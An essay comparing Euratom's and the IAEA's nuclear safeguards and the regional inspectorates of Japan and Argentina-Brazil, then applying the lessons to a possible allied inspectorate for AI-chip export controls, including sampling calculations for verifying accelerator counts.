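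Part of the burden falls on operators, who have to stop work, open containers and escort visitors. In Sweden, the national radiation authority must also attend IAEA inspections, except for some routine ones, and it decides case by case whether to attend Euratom's. Södersten explains that Sweden regards IAEA inspectors as foreign and Euratom's as part of its own system. The Soviet Union had said much the same about Euratom as a criticism, whereas Sweden meant it favourably.

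For that small outlay, governments outside the EU get a conclusion from IAEA inspectors, who do not work for the EU, have read Euratom's reports and can measure the material themselves. There is no publicly known case of the IAEA catching a diversion that Euratom had missed. The benefit is mainly deterrence, because the IAEA's checks make it much riskier to write a false Euratom report.

Södersten is more sceptical and doubts that an area with so little risk of proliferation needs two levels of verification. In her account, the IAEA has won its old contest with Euratom and now stands above it. Some of the commentators she cites think Euratom should cut its inspections, as the IAEA has done. Euratom now has to justify its role, whereas in the 1960s its defenders asked why Europe needed the IAEA.

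If Euratom stopped inspecting, Germany and Spain would have to build national control systems to replace it, and the IAEA would have to check 26 systems instead of one. France's civil plants would lose most of their inspection. The case for reducing Euratom's visits to low-risk plants is stronger than the case for abolishing either Euratom's or the IAEA's inspections.

### Shared equipment

The New Partnership Approach saved money by having both bodies share instruments, but this made their measurements less independent. Suppose a counter misses a false can one time in twenty. If each inspectorate uses its own counter, and the two counters fail for unrelated reasons, both will miss the can one time in 400. If they share a counter and its fault is the same each time, both will still miss it one time in twenty.

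The IAEA can recover much of what it loses by sharing an instrument with Euratom, provided it can test the instrument itself. It can bring a reference sample of known content and check whether the counter measures it correctly. It can also seal a camera so that nobody can open it unnoticed, and send some chemical samples to its own laboratory. Joint ownership then does little harm, because the IAEA relies on its own tests rather than Euratom's word.

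Software is harder to test in this way. In May 2026 the Joint Research Centre (2026), the European Commission's scientific service, described an AI tool that Euratom is introducing to review its surveillance footage. Euratom inspectors trained it to pick out periods when something relevant may have happened. In one six-month period, it reduced the number of events a person had to review from 700 to 11. The centre reports that the tool still finds everything that matters and that inspectors tested it at length before using it.

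If IAEA staff looked only at the 11 events, they would miss any important event that the tool had wrongly discarded among the other 689. They could test the filter by applying the sampling rule to the rejected events and viewing a random sample. If the tool had wrongly discarded five important events, the IAEA would have to view about 255 of the 689, more than a third of the original work, to have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one. It would not have to repeat the test every time, but it would have to do so whenever Euratom retrained the tool, because retraining may introduce new mistakes.

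## Whether other countries obtained the same treatment

In 1958 the AEC feared that Japan would demand whatever terms Euratom received, and Cole warned of a "Latinatom". Japan did later ask for the same treatment, and Argentina and Brazil did create a joint inspectorate. But the terms they obtained resembled those of Euratom's 1973 settlement with the IAEA, which let the agency take its own measurements, not those of the 1958 American agreement.

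### Japan

Japan had less to bargain with than the Six. By the 1970s the IAEA was already inspecting almost everything nuclear in the country under agreements with suppliers, so Japan could only ask it to inspect less, whereas the Six could offer to admit it as a concession. But Japan could withhold its ratification of the NPT, as the Euratom countries were doing.

In 1969 Japan first argued for equality with the United States and the other nuclear powers, according to declassified documents described in The Japan Times' *U.S. clashed over IAEA inspections in 1960s* (2012). When Washington resisted, Japan asked to be treated like Euratom instead. On signing the NPT in February 1970, Japan stated that its safeguards agreement must not leave it substantially worse off than other parties.

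The internal government paper *On Japan's Ratification of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1975) shows that officials were thinking mainly of the Euratom countries. They expected Japan to depend increasingly on nuclear power and wanted to keep inspections from leaking industrial secrets. In November 1973, seven months after Euratom signed its agreement, the IAEA accepted in principle that Japan would have the same inspection method and workload as Euratom, but Japan first had to organise its own system of accounting and control.

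The paper also shows why other governments would have wanted more than Japan's own assurance. Some Japanese critics of the treaty wanted Japan to remain free to build nuclear weapons. The officials replied that this freedom was unrealistic, but added that Japan could withdraw from the treaty if its security ever required such weapons. They also pointed out that since 1971 American contracts had allowed Washington to suspend enriched uranium deliveries that would conflict with American obligations under the treaty. Japan bought most of its enriched uranium from the United States, so staying outside the treaty was risky.

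Japan and the IAEA signed their agreement in March 1977, and it took effect that December. Under the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement of 4 March 1977* (1978), Japan runs a "National System" with its own inspectors, and the agency verifies the system's findings, partly through its own measurements. Under a protocol reproduced in the Japan Atomic Energy Agency's *Agreement Between the Government of Japan and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, Japanese and IAEA inspectors would visit plants at the same time, and the rules on observing inspections and handing over reports were much like Euratom's.

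The protocol also promises Japan treatment "not less favourable" than the IAEA gives other states or groups of states, such as Euratom. The promise applies only while Japan's system is as independent and technically effective as theirs.

The name "self-inspection" fits Japan better than Euratom, because Japanese officials inspect Japanese plants without inspectors from neighbouring countries. The IAEA's right to take its own measurements therefore matters even more in Japan. Japan's parity with Euratom covered only the IAEA's inspections, not the American controls on reprocessing, from which Euratom was still exempt in 1978.

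### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil wanted above all to reassure each other. They were rivals, both had stayed outside the NPT, and their military governments had sped up nuclear work in the 1970s and early 1980s. In *ABACC to the future*, Dunlap (2022) traces their cooperation to technical contacts that began in 1974 and a nuclear agreement that the two military presidents signed in 1980. After both countries returned to civilian rule, they began showing each other their most sensitive plants. A Brazilian delegation visited Argentina's enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in 1987, and Argentine experts later saw Brazil's centrifuge plant near São Paulo.

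The original inspection plan left out the IAEA. Marzo, a Brazilian officer of the joint inspectorate, recalled in a 1996 talk, *Afternoon Session*, that in 1990 technical staff were preparing for each country's nuclear commission to inspect the other's plants. They had heard nothing about international safeguards or a new organisation. The two countries exchanged lists of plants and material in January 1991 and started inspecting before they had signed a treaty. Their governments then surprised the staff by asking them to negotiate with the IAEA as well.

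Marzo did not explain the change. One likely reason is that a private understanding between two neighbours would have done little to reassure exporters, who were about to require IAEA safeguards on a customer's whole nuclear programme.

The treaty between Argentina and Brazil created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). According to ABACC (2004), the treaty took effect on 12 December 1991. The next day the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA signed a four-party agreement, but it did not take effect until March 1994, mainly because Brazil's Congress took two years to approve it. For more than two years, ABACC had a mandate to inspect everything in both countries, while the IAEA could inspect only what older agreements covered.

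This was the nearest any other group came to Euratom's position in 1958, but ABACC did little inspecting in that time. Marzo gave these figures, which leave out the IAEA's own inspections:

| Year | ABACC inspections | Person-days at plants |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 11 | 28 |
| 1993 | 35 | 106 |
| 1994 | 186 | 562 |
| 1995 | 144 | 683 |

Marzo thought the delay was useful because it gave ABACC time to prepare. Inspections rose sharply only in the year the four-party agreement took effect, which supports his view but also means that the period provides little evidence of how well a regional inspectorate works alone.

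### How ABACC inspects

Argentines inspect Brazilian plants and Brazilians inspect Argentine ones. In 1996 ABACC drew on about 70 experts, half from each country, who kept their ordinary jobs and joined it for particular inspections. A team usually paired a safeguards specialist, who concentrated on the books and measurements, with someone who knew how such a plant worked and was more likely to notice an undeclared design change. ABACC also sends samples from one country to laboratories in the other.

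ABACC has Argentines inspect Brazilian facilities and Brazilians inspect Argentine ones. This guards against national loyalty better than Euratom's system, which allows inspectors to work in their own countries, because an Argentine inspector has good reason to find a Brazilian diversion. The rule does not help if both governments want to hide the same thing, which is also the old objection to Euratom. Because ABACC has only two members, there are also no inspectors from a third country who might object.

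ABACC began unannounced inspections in 1995 at a Brazilian enrichment plant on a naval base. Marzo's Argentine colleague would tell him that a visit was likely within four weeks, then organise it without him so that no Brazilian official at ABACC knew the date. The operator could delay the inspectors on arrival by two hours at most.

No American official had such access to a French military site, and neither did Euratom. The four-party agreement, printed in the Centre for International Law's *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991), covers all nuclear activities, not just peaceful ones. Under its main exception, a state may use nuclear material for propulsion, such as in a submarine, under special procedures. The IAEA has no right to approve the activity or learn classified details about it.

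ABACC could sometimes go beyond its written powers. It asked to see a large reprocessing plant near Buenos Aires that Argentina had stopped building, although the plant held no nuclear material and Argentina did not have to show it. Inspectors visited and confirmed that work had ended. Another time, an operator refused to give inspectors information they needed. ABACC told its four commissioners, the matter reached the country's president, and the inspectors got the information within a week. Marzo thought the IAEA would have taken far longer, since its Board might not meet for three months.

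He admitted that he could not name an article giving ABACC the right to investigate a suspicion reported in the press, though he was sure the governments would cooperate. He also did not know what would happen if relations between the two countries soured. Informal access is valuable, but the countries are most likely to lose it when relations are bad, which is also when they have the most reason to want it.

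### ABACC and the IAEA

The central clause of the four-party agreement closely follows Euratom's, including the IAEA's right to make its own measurements. Under the agreement's protocol, ABACC and the IAEA must each reach independent conclusions, but should work jointly where they can. ABACC is also entitled to treatment no less favourable than that of comparable states and regional systems.

Inspections were wasteful at first. Marzo described five or six inspectors crowding into a very small laboratory that held only a few kilograms of material. IAEA inspectors brought their own radiation analysers from Vienna to be independent, but borrowed ABACC's when theirs broke. Marzo believed that 25 years of difficult dealings with Euratom had made the IAEA wary of another regional body. If he was right, Euratom's example helped ABACC obtain similar terms but made them harder to put into practice.

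ABACC has remained small. Dunlap reports that in 2020 it carried out 114 inspections and used 889 inspector-days for 77 sites, on an annual budget of about $5 million. Unlike Euratom, it did not replace the national authorities. Operators' reports pass through them before reaching ABACC and then the IAEA, and this extra step adds another check but also more paperwork.

### A place in the export rules

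ABACC gained a further privilege through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member governments agree on common conditions for nuclear exports. In June 2011 the group tightened its conditions for enrichment and reprocessing technology. According to the IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016), which reproduces the guidelines, a buyer should have a comprehensive IAEA agreement and an Additional Protocol. "Pending this", a buyer can also qualify through a regional accounting and control arrangement approved by the IAEA's Board.

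The clause does not mention ABACC, but it was clearly meant for Argentina and Brazil, neither of which had an Additional Protocol. Brazil argued that such a protocol would be costly and would put new burdens on states without nuclear weapons while the nuclear powers failed to disarm. The group decides by consensus, and both countries were members, so either could have blocked a rule that shut it out. The exception therefore reflects their bargaining power as well as other governments' confidence in ABACC.

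Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich, in *The NSG Decision on Sensitive Nuclear Transfers*, deny that the Nuclear Suppliers Group treated ABACC as equal to an Additional Protocol. Their account has some authority because Goorevich chaired one of the group's main committees. They argue that mutual inspection gave suppliers more confidence than an ordinary IAEA agreement, particularly because both countries already had the technology and ABACC had a good record. But the IAEA could conclude only that declared material in Argentina and Brazil remained in peaceful use, not that all material did. They add that a new regional scheme might not get the same credit.

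The distinction is right, because ABACC's formal powers mainly concern declared material, while an Additional Protocol is meant to find undeclared material. When someone asked Marzo in 1996 whether the IAEA could visit a factory that made centrifuges but never held nuclear material, he said both countries would refuse. The stricter export condition was supposed to close that kind of gap.

### Britain outside Euratom

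Britain relied on Euratom for routine inspection from 1973, when it joined the Community, until it left Euratom's safeguards system at the end of 2020. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, the national nuclear regulator, then took over. Parliament had passed the Nuclear Safeguards Act in 2018 to give it the powers to do so.

Britain had to replace agreements as well as inspectors. Its 1976 agreement with the IAEA also included Euratom, so Britain signed a new one in June 2018, along with a new Additional Protocol. It also arranged new or amended cooperation agreements with the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. The agreement with Japan had identified British safeguards by reference to the three-way agreement with Euratom and the IAEA. The UK Government's *UK Japan Protocol Amending Agreement Cooperation Peaceful Uses Nuclear Energy* (2023) contains the article that deletes this reference.

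Euratom membership had given Britain an inspectorate, a channel for reports to the IAEA and a system that suppliers already recognised in their treaties. A rich country with a long nuclear history could build its own inspectorate and reporting channel in a few years, but it needed each supplier's consent to have the new system recognised.

The suppliers consented even though British officials would now inspect British plants. This suggests that the suppliers did not insist on a multinational inspectorate as long as the IAEA had access. But Britain was an easy case because it was a close ally that already had nuclear weapons, so a diversion there would not have created a new nuclear power. Other Europeans no longer help inspect British plants, and the IAEA has no duty to visit many of them, which leaves the national regulator as the only regular inspector at those plants.

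### Schemes that were never built

Dunlap calls ABACC the world's only bilateral safeguards agency. North and South Korea came closest to creating another when they agreed in 1992 to inspect each other through a joint commission, but they could not settle the terms, and no inspection took place. Nuclear specialists proposed an "Asiatom" in the 1990s, but governments did not create one. Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory, has suggested a scheme like ABACC to build trust among the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Iran.

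Two ABACC directors whom Dunlap interviewed in 2014 disagreed about how well their system would work in the Middle East. Orpet Peixoto thought parts of it could work there. Sonia Fernández Moreno was more doubtful, because in South America trust had begun among engineers and only later reached political leaders. Both thought that countries preferred nuclear-weapon-free zones to strict inspection, and membership figures support this view, since the zones have 114 members and ABACC has two.

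A regional inspectorate needs neighbours who are worried enough about each other to want inspections but friendly enough to allow them. Dunlap adds that it is unlikely to work where only one side has nuclear weapons, as in Korea or between Israel and Iran. He suggests India and Pakistan as better candidates because both have them. However, their inspectors would have to enter weapons plants or exempt them, and France showed how much such an exemption weakens inspection.

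In its planned nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia, the United States was again willing to depart from the usual standard for a favoured customer. It negotiated the deal bilaterally, without waiting for a regional body in the Gulf. *Agência atômica aprova acordo nuclear entre Estados Unidos e Arábia Saudita*, published by the Brazilian trade site Petronotícias in November 2026, reports that the deal allows inspections at two hours' notice, but only at nuclear installations. The IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, called the terms "very satisfactory" although they do not include an Additional Protocol.

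### Whether a supplier did it again

Canada also accepted Euratom's inspections in its 1959 agreement, but no supplier is known to have accepted any other regional inspectorate without the IAEA inspecting above it.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines now rule out such treatment for most sales. Under a policy from April 1992, members should supply a state without nuclear weapons only if it has an IAEA agreement covering all its peaceful nuclear material. A regional arrangement can temporarily replace an Additional Protocol, but not that agreement. The guidelines are political commitments and leave one small opening for regional inspection. If the IAEA can no longer apply safeguards, the supplier and the buyer should work out "appropriate verification measures", which could in principle include inspection by a regional body.

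The rule does not apply to sales to nuclear-weapon states, so a supplier can still send fuel to a French plant that Euratom inspects but the IAEA does not. This is the closest surviving equivalent of the 1958 arrangement.

Timing explains much of the difference. By the time Japan, Argentina and Brazil negotiated their terms, the IAEA had inspectors and a standard agreement. The three countries could ask for lighter IAEA inspection, but they could not argue, as Euratom's supporters had in 1958, that IAEA inspection was unavailable.

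## What the case implies for allied chip-producing countries

No international agency inspects AI chips, so the countries that make them could argue, as Euratom's supporters did in 1958, that nobody else is available to inspect them. Most of those countries are American allies or close partners. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design most of the accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run large AI models. TSMC makes them in Taiwan with memory from South Korea, and chip factories depend on machines from ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

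Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the EU could run an inspectorate to assure Washington that American-designed chips were not reaching China, much as Euratom assured the United States about reactor fuel. The allies and the United States could also use it together to assure China that the whole bloc was keeping an agreement to limit AI development, but the Soviet Union refused to accept that kind of assurance from Euratom in the 1960s.

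### American export rules and chip smuggling

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the restrictions, with mixed success. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Such estimates are very uncertain because researchers have to extrapolate from the ten or so schemes that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered.

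AI chips change hands often, which helps smugglers. A chip may pass from its designer to a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a data centre, and since the factories are abroad, American police have few chances to intervene. In March 2026 prosecutors indicted three men linked to Super Micro, an American server maker. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how the group allegedly sent the real servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that American policymakers are also looking into Megaspeed, a Chinese company that made deals worth $12 billion for Nvidia chips. Some of those chips may have gone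 to China.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened its chip export rules on 19 November 2026. Under its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer has an American parent company. They also need a licence if they know a data centre will rent a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, wherever the data centre is. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s.

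Congress may go further. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress had yet to pass. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chip-making equipment and give allies 150 days to align their own controls. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips abroad. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes the head of an AI advocacy group, who put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing at up to 65 per cent.

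The Chip Security Act leaves the choice of method to the department. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version a House committee approved in March, which lists "periodic on-site audits" as one option and allows up to a year before any requirement begins. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that a company could prepare for a periodic audit. The objection is sound, and the Super Micro case supports it.

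Nvidia said on 30 November that it would run its own checks by requiring neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) adds that Nvidia gave no start date, and that researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology put the accuracy of such location checks at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, just across the strait.

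Allied governments have little part in this checking. Washington has mostly set the terms, and the allies have bargained over them. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have sorted countries into tiers for chip exports, but BIS dropped it four months later, amid protests from industry and allies. There appears to be no joint inspectorate for chips, and no treaty that would create one.

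### What AI researchers have borrowed from the IAEA

Proposals for checking AI agreements often use the IAEA as a reference point, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which considers physical inspection usable now but too labour-intensive for continuous monitoring. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) adopts the agency's distinction between checking that a declaration is correct and checking that it is complete. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests documenting every transfer of a chip along the supply chain and inspecting chip factories. It also considers a common export list under which sellers would in effect need a licence from an international authority.

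Avellar and Grunewald write mainly about American export controls, but they think the same methods could later support an international agreement. They would rely on private auditors accredited by BIS, because the bureau has a small budget and outdated technology. No such accreditation exists yet. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) comes closer to the idea of a bloc by proposing an American-led partnership of allies as well as an international agency. The comparison with Euratom below is based on the nuclear history, not on these sources.

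### Euratom's conditions and the chip makers'

Euratom's inspections worked as well as they did because of conditions that the chip-producing countries only partly share.

| Condition | Euratom | Allied chip producers |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power over companies | Its regulations bind operators directly | Each country enforces its own law; American export law also follows the chips abroad |
| Inspectors of several nationalities | One permanent service | No joint service |
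| Rivalry inside the bloc | Members wanted to watch West Germany | Companies compete, but the allies do not fear one another's chips |
| A supplier able to cut off supply | The United States, from outside | Several members, at different stages of production |
| A countable item | Fuel assemblies, but not plutonium powder | Accelerators with individual serial numbers and cryptographic keys |
| Acceptance by outsiders | Only with IAEA measurements | Untested |

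Under American law, BIS can fine a foreign reseller and the Justice Department can seek his extradition. But Avellar and Grunewald point out that tracing chips after a foreign company has bought them may require access to that company's records and premises, which depends on the foreign government's cooperation. Euratom avoided this problem because its members had given the Commission direct authority over companies. The EU could do the same for data centres in its own territory by passing a regulation. It has no such authority in Japan, South Korea or Taiwan, so a wider inspectorate would need a new treaty. Taiwan's participation would be harder to arrange because none of the other governments recognises it diplomatically. This need not prevent inspections there, since the IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear plants although Taiwan is not a member.

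A more serious gap in the comparison is that allied chip producers have less reason to police one another than Euratom's members did. France and the Netherlands had an obvious reason to care whether German plutonium was missing. If a Taiwanese reseller sends a thousand accelerators to China, the Dutch may disapprove, but the loss does not threaten them in the same way. Commercial competition gives producers some reason to watch each other, because a company that obeys the rules loses business to one that does not. But it also gives every producer a reason to want less strict inspections, since all of them could then sell more to China, whereas none of Euratom's members stood to gain from another member's bomb.

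The power to cut off supply is more evenly spread than it was in 1958. The United States controls most of the designs, Taiwan controls most of the manufacturing, and ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Withholding designs to punish Taiwan would stop production of American companies' own chips. American threats are more believable against countries that only buy chips. The penalties are also more finely graduated than those in the 1958 agreement. For countries that tolerate evasion, BIS now lists possible penalties that include import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower export status.

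Accelerators are much easier to count than plutonium. An operator cannot explain a missing accelerator as residue in the pipes, and there is no measurement error that could conceal a theft. Unlike a copied sticker, the chip can also prove its identity, because it holds a secret key that it uses to answer a challenge.

### Where the analogy fails

An inspectorate run by chip-producing countries would have the most authority inside those countries, but smugglers usually divert chips after a sale to a third country. BIS has put Malaysia and Singapore on its new list because it thinks the risk is highest in countries like these, and neither would belong to a bloc of producers. Most of the fuel Euratom monitored stayed in its members' own plants, yet it still lost the cargo of the *Scheersberg A* during a shipment. Chips are routinely shipped and resold, so the countries that buy them would have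 to join the scheme or let its inspectors in.

A company in Beijing can use an accelerator in Johor remotely. The November rule requires a licence for such services above the threshold, including when a data centre takes on the Chinese customer after the chips arrive. Misusing plutonium requires moving or processing it, but a data centre can change what its chips are doing in minutes, so inspectors would need to see customer accounts as well as serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing how much computing capacity cloud companies provide to each customer, a method they rate as new and of medium effectiveness.

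An agreement to limit AI development would demand more of inspectors than Euratom did. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would have inspectors confirm that chips are not training forbidden models. If they could not, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. Euratom's rule that material must be used as declared is loosely similar, but its inspectors had much longer to notice a change.

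Because the allies supply the chips, they know how many they have made, an advantage that Euratom lacked. Only a few factories can make the best accelerators, so an inspectorate with access to their output figures could compare production with the chips it found in use to help check whether declarations were complete. This check would work less well as China builds more of its own chips, which the bloc does not count.

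Counting chips may also matter less over time. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms, weak enforcement and a growing grey market have already undermined the idea that chips are a permanent bottleneck, and that smaller models are becoming more valuable. Plutonium, by contrast, is as necessary for a plutonium bomb as it was in 1958. But the largest training runs still need very many advanced chips, so there is still a case for counting them, though a weaker one.

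### Re-checking a report on 10,000 accelerators

Suppose an allied inspectorate reports that 10,000 accelerators are in the data centres where they should be, when in fact 100 have gone. An outside body wants to test the report without counting everything. It picks serial numbers at random from the list and asks to see those chips at short notice. The sampling rule that IAEA inspectors can use for cans of plutonium gives the number of checks needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one gap:

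10,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/100)) ≈ 295

The number depends on how large a loss the outside body wants to detect.

| Accelerators missing from 10,000 | Checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2,590 |
| 100 | 295 |
| 760 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 30 |

Chips have no agreed equivalent of the IAEA's significant quantity. One candidate is the threshold in the November rule, about 760 H100s, although the Commerce Department set it for a different purpose. It would also take fewer of the newer, faster chips to reach it. By that standard, 39 checks would be enough. The method also scales well. With 100,000 accelerators and 1,000 missing, the outside body would need 299 checks, only four more than for the smaller fleet.

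Thieves rarely take single chips, however. Accelerators usually come in servers of eight, so the 100 missing chips would more likely be about 13 whole servers out of 1,250. An inspector who opened 37 servers and counted every chip in them would check 296 chips but have only about a one-in-three chance of finding a gap. She would need to open around 260 different servers to get back to a 95 per cent chance, so counting eight chips at a time saves her little work.

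The outside body also has to choose for itself which serial numbers to check, after the inspectorate has submitted its list. It should not reuse the inspectorate's sample, which is largely what the IAEA did with Euratom's.

Dummy servers are another problem. If an inspector recognises one only half the time, she must make 590 checks instead of 295. A better test is to switch the chip on and have it answer a cryptographic challenge, which Avellar and Grunewald recommend as confirmation when serial numbers alone might mislead.

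They also suggest asking owners to send chips in. An owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship a randomly chosen accelerator to a nearby American embassy or similar office, and a chip already in China would be hard to produce in time. They expect little disruption because data centres already replace faulty chips, about 0.45 per cent a year in one fleet of 1,056. In a fleet of 10,000 that comes to about 45 replacements a year, and a single round of 295 requests would be more than six times that. If the outside body asked for only 45 chips, it would have a 36 per cent chance of selecting at least one of 100 missing chips. Return requests are easy to use as a deterrent, but visits are more practical for a sample of 295.

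A remote check could cover all 10,000 chips. A trusted server sends each chip a message and times the reply. A quick reply proves that the chip is near the server, because no signal travels faster than light. According to Tavenner, CSET's researchers simulated more than ten million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timed messages in any of them. The researchers still recommended inspections as a supplement. The messages reach only chips that are installed and connected, and a smuggler who controls one of the servers can falsify the result.

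Who runs the servers therefore matters. Nvidia's system relies on Nvidia's own servers. An outside body that accepted their readings would be relying on the company it was supposed to check, or at least on a company with an interest in the answer. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a server network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. ABACC's annual budget falls within that range, so an independent network would be affordable.

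None of these checks would reveal 2,000 accelerators that were never on the list. To find those, the outside body would have to compare the list with the factories' production records, and it would need a way to confirm that the records were accurate.

### The case for letting the bloc check itself

Speed matters because designers bring out new chips every year or two. If it were all that mattered, the United States would do better to extend its own inspections than to wait for an allied body. Avellar and Grunewald chose methods that BIS, exporters or auditors could introduce in about a year. An allied body might still start sooner than a global one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that the IAEA did not have its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding. Euratom had visited every member with nuclear installations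 within three years of its treaty taking effect, but that doesn't include the time spent negotiating the treaty, and the chip producers would have to negotiate one first.

Trade secrets are a stronger reason to keep outside inspectors away. The same work on an IAEA for AI describes how American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing secrets. TSMC and ASML would certainly resist Chinese inspectors on their production lines. They might not welcome allied ones either, because Samsung competes with TSMC. An inspectorate could avoid much of the problem by counting finished chips as they leave the factory and again in data centres, since the finished chips reveal little about how TSMC makes them. But outsiders could do the same counting without learning much more, which weakens the argument for excluding them.

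I find the argument from consent most persuasive. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands have to enforce many of the rules on their own companies, and they are more likely to do so willingly if they help write the rules and employ some of the inspectors. Without allied inspectors, American officials would be asking for access as foreigners. The protests against the Diffusion Rule show how allies react when Washington ranks them, and Cole also complained about such ranking in 1958. A joint inspection service might appeal to Malaysia or Singapore too, if they could join as full members rather than only be inspected. Equal treatment also won over West Germany.

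### Commercial interest and leniency

The producers all earn money from the product they would be checking, and the industry's claims about what is feasible have not been reliable. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives had told Congressman Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, that the company could meet the requirements. Foster's word is the only evidence, since the representatives put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment. But the company's later decision to impose tracking on its own customers makes his account easy to believe.

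Public inspectors would be more independent than the companies themselves. Euratom promoted nuclear power as well as inspecting it, yet it was strict with Advanced Nuclear Fuels. Chip-producing countries could go further and keep their inspectorate separate from the ministries that promote the industry. Even then, governments that depend on the chip companies for jobs and tax revenue would have a reason to fund fewer inspectors. A finding that a major customer in Singapore had diverted chips could cost Nvidia billions of dollars in sales, and TSMC would lose orders too.

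Leniency among friends is harder to fix, because a supplier is also prone to being lenient towards its allies. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) announced that it would remove the United Arab Emirates from two restricted country groups. Under the November rule, members of one of those groups need licences for advanced chips. The bureau cited the UAE's status as a defence partner and its support for American security interests, including a military operation. The State Department had similarly cited NATO ties when it accepted Euratom's inspections, but an ally's loyalty does not stop smugglers from operating in its territory.

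This is an argument for having outsiders re-check inspectors' work, whether the inspectors are American or allied. For export controls, either an international agency or the United States could re-check the allies' work. The United States could accept the allied inspectorate's reports on condition that American auditors chose and checked their own random sample, a right it never obtained from Euratom. It should ask for that right before the allies set up their inspectorate, while it can still make the right a condition of easier access to chips.

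Insiders could also help expose chip smuggling. According to Senator Warner's office (2026), the Senate passed a bill in May that would reward whistleblowers who report it. A US reward would give employees of an allied reseller, or of the inspectorate itself, a reason to report it even if their own government preferred not to know.

### Would China believe it?

China is the target of the present export rules, so nobody is asking it to trust the people who enforce them. It objects to the rules themselves. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports China's reaction in July to the plan to put the three chip bills into the defence bill. A better inspectorate would not answer that objection, because it would make the rules more effective against China.

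Beijing's trust would matter if the United States and China agreed to limit AI development or the use of large numbers of chips, but they have announced no such agreement. When Trump and Xi met in September 2026, Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) described pressure from Senate Democrats over Trump's dealings with Xi. Axios reported that the two governments had agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents. Both would be useful before any negotiation over limits, but neither requires inspectors.

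If an agreement followed, China would have at least as much reason to reject the bloc's own reports as the Soviet Union had in 1967. The Soviet Union worried mainly about West Germany, whereas an AI agreement would be of little use to China unless it covered the United States, which has the leading companies and would be the bloc's strongest member. American inspectors would then help certify American data centres to China, their country's main rival. The other allies could not easily correct a false report, because they depend on American designs and, in several cases, on American troops.

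The allies can test their position by asking whether they would accept the same arrangement from China. China could set up an inspectorate with Russia or other partners and report that all of Huawei's accelerators were in permitted use. Washington and Tokyo would not accept that report without inspecting for themselves, and they would have to give China the same access they demanded from it. Fear of a "Sovatom", a Soviet-bloc counterpart that would inspect itself, worked against Euratom in the 1960s in the same way.

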